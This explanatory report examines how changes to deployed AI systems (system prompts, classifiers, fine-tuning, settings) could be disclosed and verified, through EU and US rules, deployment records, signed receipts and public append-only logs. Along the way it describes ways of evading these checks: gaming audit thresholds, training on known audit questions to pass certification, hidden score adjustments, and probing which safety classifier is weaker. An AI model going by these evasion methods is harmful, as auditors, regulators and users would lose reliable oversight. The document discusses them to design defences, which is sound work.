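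One new rule could already apply when a classifier is removed, whether or not the system is high-risk. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed to do this, as well as systems that can foreseeably do it and lack adequate safeguards. According to the European Union's explanatory text, those safeguards can include classifiers, filters and prompt guardrails. Removing a classifier could therefore make an image generator illegal without changing its weights.

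It is less clear when the ban on providers applies. It covers placing a system on the market or putting it into service, and both terms refer to a first supply or first use. A company might therefore argue that the ban doesn't cover removing a filter a year after launch. That argument looks weak because the safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report, which can happen only after release.

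For a **short fine-tuning run**, the result depends on who does it. If another company modifies a general-purpose model, the European Commission uses one-third of the original training computation as an indicative threshold for treating that company as the provider of a new model. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. The number of weights usually stays the same in fine-tuning, so

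new computation ÷ original computation ≈ new data ÷ original data

If the developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and a hiring company fine-tunes it on 10 million, the company uses about 0.00007% as much data as the developer did. To reach one-third of the developer's total, it would need 5 trillion tokens, or 500,000 times as much data as it used.

If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses one-third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A weight-lineage record that proved how much computation each stage took would make this substitute unnecessary.

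Computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes, and the European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for capability. The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small training run that removed a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests could arguably meet that test while staying far below the one-third compute threshold. But the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure as the condition itself. The guidelines aren't binding on providers, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

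Even a company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification, including any new training data. A company below the threshold may still have duties as the provider of a high-risk system. If the hiring company's fine-tuning changes how the tool treats different groups of applicants, the company might need a new assessment of the tool even though it doesn't have to document the model.

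### What American rules cover

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but the government can set conditions on the AI it buys. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It directed the White House budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing any built-in ideological judgements through the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. It also told the office to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights. The order therefore treats the system prompt as useful evidence of how a model behaves, and the Grok incidents support that view.

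The budget office's memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), sets a minimum for contracts. Vendors must provide an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, resources for users and a way to give feedback. Agencies that need more can ask for details such as training, system prompts, content moderation and changes that another company has made to the developer's model. An agency that sees a prompt when it signs a contract still has no assurance that the vendor will keep using it. It would be sensible for the contract to require the vendor to report later edits.

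California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers some changes made after a model's release. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

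SB 53 requires each of these larger developers to publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The law itself doesn't define "substantially modified". This is flexible, but it lets each developer set the threshold for its own reports.

A new system prompt probably wouldn't count, because the law refers to a modified model. A short fine-tuning run would count only if it were substantial by the developer's own criteria. Removing a classifier is the hardest case, because it leaves the model unchanged. But if the developer had promised in its framework to keep that classifier, it would have to publish a material change to the framework, and its reasons for the change, within 30 days.

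### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall, whose scorecard measured what providers disclose about updates, argue that terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" are too vague. They add that the EU's computation threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and does not cover many changes to the rest of a deployed system. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

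| Trigger | Examples | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Updated documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, router, tool, tokenizer or computing budget for answers | A logged disclosure within a fixed period |

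The component trigger would add the most to existing rules, because it doesn't depend on anyone measuring an effect. It would have required xAI to disclose all three of Grok's prompt changes in 2025. It would probably have covered Anthropic's decision to lower Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which changed how much computation went into answers. But the list doesn't include agent software, where the bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning occurred. The drift trigger could easily have missed that bug, as Anthropic's own tests did.

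A capability trigger could also lead regulators to reconsider a product's status under Article 25 of the AI Act. Abraham and Bucknall link the computation threshold to the same article, but this seems to be a mistake, because Article 25 concerns high-risk systems and the Commission's threshold determines who counts as the provider of a general-purpose model.

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers could game the thresholds by keeping results stable on the official tests while their systems' behaviour changed elsewhere. They suggest changing the tests regularly and giving qualified outsiders some questions that providers never see, but they expect these measures to reduce the problem, not eliminate it.

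Providers could also split a large change into small ones. If the threshold were a 5-point drop in the refusal rate for harmful requests, a provider could make four updates that each lowered it by 4 points without triggering a re-evaluation, although the total drop would be 16 points. Comparing each update with the last fully evaluated version would prevent this.

Another objection is that somebody has to decide which behaviour matters and how much change is too much. A drift test that ran daily with a 1% chance of a false alarm would produce three or four false alarms a year on a system that never changed. Requiring a larger change before raising an alarm would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real changes. The choice depends on how regulators weigh unnecessary work for providers against undetected harm to users, and they can't settle that by collecting more data. For refusals, regulators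 would also have to weigh dangerous answers against needless refusals.

Abraham and Bucknall leave these choices open and describe their thresholds as illustrative. The component trigger avoids most of them by requiring a log entry for every change, but the important entries could then be hard to find among the trivial ones. The proposal also works best for services that a provider hosts itself. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can modify and deploy them, and the developer may not know about the change.

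## Extending the training chain or linking a separate deployment record

Abraham and Bucknall's proposed component trigger would make operators log every change to a deployed system. The log would need a format and a connection to the record of the weights. Operators could add every component to the training chain, or keep that chain for the weights and link it to a separate deployment record. Customers and regulators could instead rely on tests of behaviour, or use inventories for everything except the weights.

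### One chain or two linked records

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, proposes a single chain that runs from the training data to each answer. Every signed statement in the chain contains the hash of the one before it, so an auditor can trace an answer back through the deployment and the weights to the data. Song also puts several components under one commitment, including the weights and hidden prompts. A single chain is simpler for customers because they don't have to work out which lineage record belongs to which product.

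Extending the training chain is difficult because the components change at different speeds and belong to different organisations. An airline might use the same weights for months while its fare rules change every hour. If one identifier covered both, correcting a comma in the fare rules would produce a new identifier, and a customer couldn't tell from it whether the weights had changed. Also, neither the company that trained the model nor the airline can vouch for both the training and the airline's prompt.

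Two linked records avoid these problems. The developer signs the lineage record once, and each operator signs its own deployment record, which includes the final weight commitment from the lineage. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have different deployment records that point to the same lineage record. Camargo (2026) supports this separation in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writing "Model ≠ Deployed System" and arguing that auditing one is different from auditing the other. The main drawback is that someone may check the lineage and forget to check the deployment.

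### Relying on tests or inventories

The best argument for behavioural tests is that they cover the whole system, including components that nobody thought to list. A test could have caught the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, whereas a record would have listed the faulty compiler as normal.

But as with the alarms from API monitoring, a test can't always identify the component responsible. Camargo proves this for software that adjusts a model's scores just before it picks a token. Suppose a model recommends the Grand Hotel half the time and the Plaza half the time, and the Grand pays the operator to change this to 80% and 20%. The serving software can produce exactly these percentages by adding ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 0.47, to the Grand's score and ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5), or −0.92, to the Plaza's. Another company could train a model that produces the same percentages without any adjustment.

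Someone who sees only the answers can't distinguish these two systems, however many questions they ask. The adjustment doesn't change the weights file or add any text to the prompt. Camargo accepts that other evidence, such as response times or access to the servers, might reveal the adjustment.

Supporters of inventories can point out that companies already have formats and software for them, and that an inventory can be signed. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues describe an inventory that uses signatures and hashes to link datasets, training code, weights, configuration and the software that runs the model. They say the AI extensions of SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used inventory formats, lack such links. But they leave open how detailed an inventory should be, and a list of components doesn't show which version of the system produced a particular answer.

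Two linked records seem the best choice, but tests are also necessary. An operator could also generate its inventory from the same data, since a deployment record is in effect an inventory with commitments, dates and a link to the weights.

### A deployment record for the airline

For the airline's refund assistant, the record could look like this.

| Entry | What the airline records |
|---|---|
| Weights | The final commitment in the lineage record, and any adapters or steering vectors |
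| System prompt | A salted hash of the fully assembled instructions |
| Settings | A salted hash of the temperature, reasoning effort, length limit and any score adjustments |
| Retrieval corpus | The root of a Merkle tree built from the fare rules, with commitments to the embedding model and index |
| Tools | A hash of the tool list and permissions, and the address of each remote service |
| Classifiers | A salted commitment to each classifier's weights, rules and blocking threshold |
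| Software | Hashes of the agent software and serving software |
| Dates | When the record takes effect, and which earlier record it replaces, if any |
| Previous record | The hash of the last record that the airline published |

The airline signs the whole list. If it uses a closed model through an API, the model's provider has to supply the weight commitment. The provider may also add its own classifiers or hidden instructions, so it would need its own deployment record, which the airline's record could link to.

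The settings are the clearest example of why some entries need a salt. Suppose an outsider expects the airline to use one of 21 temperatures, five effort levels and 100 length limits, with no score adjustments. A laptop could hash all 10,500 combinations in a fraction of a second and find the one that matches. A prompt has many more possible wordings, but someone with a leaked copy could try likely edits. *AEX*, a design for signed API responses, warns that outsiders could guess short requests and answers in the same way (Guan, 2026). Adding a private 32-byte salt to each entry before hashing makes such guessing infeasible.

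The airline should keep the same salt for as long as the text stays the same. The salted hash then stays the same across records, and anyone can see that the prompt hasn't changed. If the airline chose a new salt for every record, the hash would change every time, and outsiders couldn't tell a rewritten prompt from an unchanged one. When the text changes, the airline should choose a new salt, because an auditor may have learned the old one.

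In a dispute, the airline gives the auditor the prompt and its salt, and the auditor checks that they produce the published hash.

### One day of changes

Suppose the airline updates its fare rules every hour, starting at midnight. An employee edits the system prompt at 9:20, and at 14:30 the airline begins a trial that sends 5% of requests through a new output classifier.

| Time | Change | New records | In force afterwards |
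|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 to 9:00 | Ten corpus updates | 1 to 10 | 10 |
| 9:20 | Prompt edit | 11 | 11 |
| 10:00 to 14:00 | Five corpus updates | 12 to 16 | 16 |
| 14:30 | Classifier trial begins | 17 | 16 and 17 |
| 15:00 to 23:00 | Nine corpus updates, each requiring a record for both classifiers | 18 to 35 | 34 and 35 |

Record 17 doesn't replace record 16, because the old classifier still handles 95% of requests. If every new record cancelled the previous one, most customers that afternoon would get answers from a configuration that had officially ended. The previous record's hash therefore establishes only the order of publication, and the airline has to state separately which record each new one replaces. Records 10 and 11 may also overlap briefly in the morning, with both in force until 9:30 if the servers take ten minutes to load the new prompt. In gradual rollouts like Anthropic's,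 such overlaps can last days.

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant wrongly refused to discuss a refund at 14:50. The time narrows the search to records 16 and 17. The new classifier, on trial at the time, could well be the more likely cause, even though it handled only 5% of requests. Say the old classifier wrongly blocks 1% of refund questions and the new one blocks 30%. Of every 10,000 refund questions, the old classifier gets 9,500 and blocks 95, while the new one gets 500 and blocks 150. The new classifier would then account for 61% of the wrongful refusals.

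### A receipt for each response

The airline can settle the question by attaching a short signed receipt to each response. The receipt contains a hash of the request, a hash of the response, the time and the number of the deployment record. It should also include a random number from the customer's software, which stops the airline from reusing an old receipt and makes the request harder to guess from its hash.

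Guan's design provides most of this, but an operator would have to add the record number. It also works for answers that arrive piece by piece. The server hashes the pieces in a chain, so the customer's software can detect any that are missing, altered or out of order. In a test on one computer with a simulated model, checking a simple response took about half a millisecond.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed services from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none issued a certificate linking an answer to its input, the weights and the protected environment that produced it, or offered cryptographic evidence of where retrieved documents came from. However, Anthropic and Google already sign their models' reasoning so that their servers can recognise it when a customer's software sends it back. Signing text at this scale is therefore practical, but providers would still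 need a signature that covers the final answer and identifies the configuration.

### Public append-only logs

If only the airline keeps the chain of records, it could rewrite an old record, recalculate all the later hashes and sign everything again.

It can rule this out by sending each record to a public append-only log that another organisation runs. The log arranges the records in a Merkle tree and regularly signs the root. The log can prove that a given record is in the tree, and that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. Anyone who has kept yesterday's root can detect a deleted or altered record. Microsoft has a similar service for software signatures and compares it to a notary because it permanently records who signed what and when.

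A dishonest log operator could show one tree to auditors and another to customers. Auditors and customers can catch this if they compare the roots they received. Website security certificates already go into public logs, but Sachde points out that browsers don't check whether every certificate they receive is there. Instead, they require signed promises from two logs, which is weaker protection because the logs' operators could collude.

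### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple keeps a log of software releases for Private Cloud Compute, an AI service it introduced in 2024 to handle requests that need a larger model than an Apple device can run. In its description of the service, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish hashes of all the code in every production release in an append-only log, from which it can't remove a release without leaving evidence. It also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days so that researchers can inspect it.

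The user's device enforces the log. Before sending a request, it checks each server's attestation, then encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. This is the most useful part of the design to copy because it gives the operator a strong reason to log every release.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the system's extension to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres in June 2026. Apple added an append-only ledger of the hardware there. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers. The extension suggests that the approach can work on other companies' hardware, although Apple was still phasing in the full protections over the summer. Apple (2026) also published a standard audit report, called a SOC 3 report, on its controls over the system that sets up Private Cloud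 Compute servers.

However, Apple designed the log to protect privacy, and it is less useful for explaining behaviour. The device assembles the request, including the prompt, the choice of model and the settings, so Apple could change instructions that the device adds without changing the server software or its log entry. Apple also makes the devices that do the checking. The airline's customers would need someone else's software to check its records, because an airline that wanted to cheat could also alter its own app.

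### The IETF draft and checks before release

Sharif's draft has separate signed statements for the training data, the weights, the deployment and each answer. An optional fifth statement links a compressed file to the original weights and records how much each layer changed. This is a useful addition to a lineage record because operators often serve compressed weights.

The draft is meant to link every answer to the "deployment configuration" that produced it, but its deployment statement identifies little beyond the weights, the hardware, the signing key and the date. It has no fields for the system prompt, retrieval corpus, tools or classifiers. The hardware attestation might reveal a new prompt, but the draft doesn't require the attestation to cover the prompt. Sharif also excludes methods of verifying behaviour. One solution would be to add the hash of a full deployment record to the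 deployment statement. The draft is one person's submission, not an agreed standard, and this version was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose earlier checks, made before a company lets a model, dataset or software package into its systems. The supplier provides signed claims about training, such as the versions of the data and code. Other claims cover release details such as the file format, scan results and the permissions the model needs. A program called a promotion gate checks the claims and scans the files, then allows, quarantines or blocks them.

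In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists the fixes the team needs to make, such as repackaging it in a safer format.

These checks can stop a bad file before it reaches customers, but they end once the file passes the gate. Evidence of how the software behaves while running is optional, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scans can't reliably find hidden behaviours in the weights. They had a plan for testing the gate but no results yet. Neither their proposal nor the IETF draft requires an entry for the airline's 9:20 prompt edit.

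### Keeping prompts and classifiers secret

Companies may object that their prompts are trade secrets and that details of their classifiers would help attackers. Salted hashes conceal the contents, but the records still reveal when something changed. An attacker who had found a way past a classifier could see that the airline replaced it the next day.

Receipts create a more serious problem, because someone trying to get harmful requests past the safeguards could use the record numbers to learn which answers came from the trial, then concentrate on whichever classifier was weaker. The airline could instead put a salted hash of the record number in the receipt and reveal the number only to an auditor or in a dispute. The airline still couldn't change the number afterwards, but customers could no longer look up the record themselves. An open record number is probably fine for refunds, but a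 hidden one would be safer for a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons.

### Coping with frequent changes

Thirty-five records a day would take up very little storage, and the software that releases each change could create them automatically. But a reader looking for the prompt edit would have to find it among 34 other records.

The airline could fix this by giving the retrieval corpus its own log. It would then need only three deployment records for the same day: one for the original configuration, one for the edited prompt and one for the classifier trial. The corpus log would have 24 entries, and each receipt would reference both a deployment record and a corpus root. If an assistant keeps notes about each customer, the receipt could similarly include a salted hash of the current notes.

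The lineage record wouldn't change that day. With a single chain, every hourly update to the fare rules would add to it.

### Remote tools that the operator can't fix

The airline can only log the behavior of a remote tool, such as the payment company's. The receipt is a good place to store hashes of each request and reply.

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. When a model asks to use a tool, the software treats the request as a proposal and checks it before running it. The design also includes an append-only log, and the researchers tested it with up to 50,000 of these proposals.

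The payment company could also publish its own deployment record and sign its replies. Guan has a similar arrangement for companies that handle messages to or from the model. Each company that alters a message signs a statement linking the version it received to the version it passed on. An investigator could then find out which company changed a reply, but would need other evidence to learn whether the refund went through.

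### What the signer leaves out

Song objects that a signed receipt is only "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". This objection is strong because the airline could sign a receipt for record 16 while using a prompt that appears in no record. The public log wouldn't help, since nobody would have submitted that prompt to it.

A standard form with compulsory entries would help a little. If the airline has to write "none" when it uses no adapters, it can't hide an adapter by leaving the entry blank and would have to sign a false statement. A leaked prompt could then be strong evidence, because an auditor could ask the airline to open the commitment and compare the committed prompt with the leaked one.

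Guan's design also lets customers' software mark a receipt as required, in which case a service that can't provide one should return an error. This prevents an operator from quietly dropping receipts, but not from signing false ones.

Catching a false receipt requires evidence that doesn't depend on the signer's honesty, such as attestation. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service in which the attested software fixes exactly which model files are used, and every connection between the service's parts includes a check that the expected log is in use.

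Random audits are another option. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to its reference model in advance. With each response, it returns a commitment to the scores the model calculated while choosing tokens, so it can't change them if an auditor later picks that response. Storing the scores takes about one kilobyte per token, or half a megabyte for a 500-token answer, and the provider can delete them after the deadline for requesting an audit. These commitments would help catch a substituted model, but to catch a secret edit to the system prompt, an auditor would need a proof that also covered the prompt.

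### False confidence

Even an honest, complete record could make people trust a system too much. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed how a provider could pass a cryptographic audit with a bad model. The provider saw the audit questions in advance and designed its training data around them. The resulting model scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on new data of the same kind.

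The provider trained the model by the normal procedure, and the audited model was the one it would deploy. Both a weight-lineage record and a deployment record would therefore have been correct. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found that six were at least partly vulnerable to this type of attack.

Their solution is to test with fresh data that is independent of the model and its training data. The operator would publish its deployment record before the auditor chose the questions, as in Liang and colleagues' proofs. The results apply to that record, so a test of the airline's record 10 wouldn't automatically cover record 11, which has a different prompt. The auditor would also need new questions for the next test, because the airline would have seen the old ones.

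Safronov and colleagues similarly say that "trusted" in their signed inventory doesn't mean secure. Even if the airline published 35 accurate records in a day, its assistant could give customers the wrong refund advice that whole day. If the airline displays a label such as "verified", it should specify which components were checked and when the whole system was last tested.
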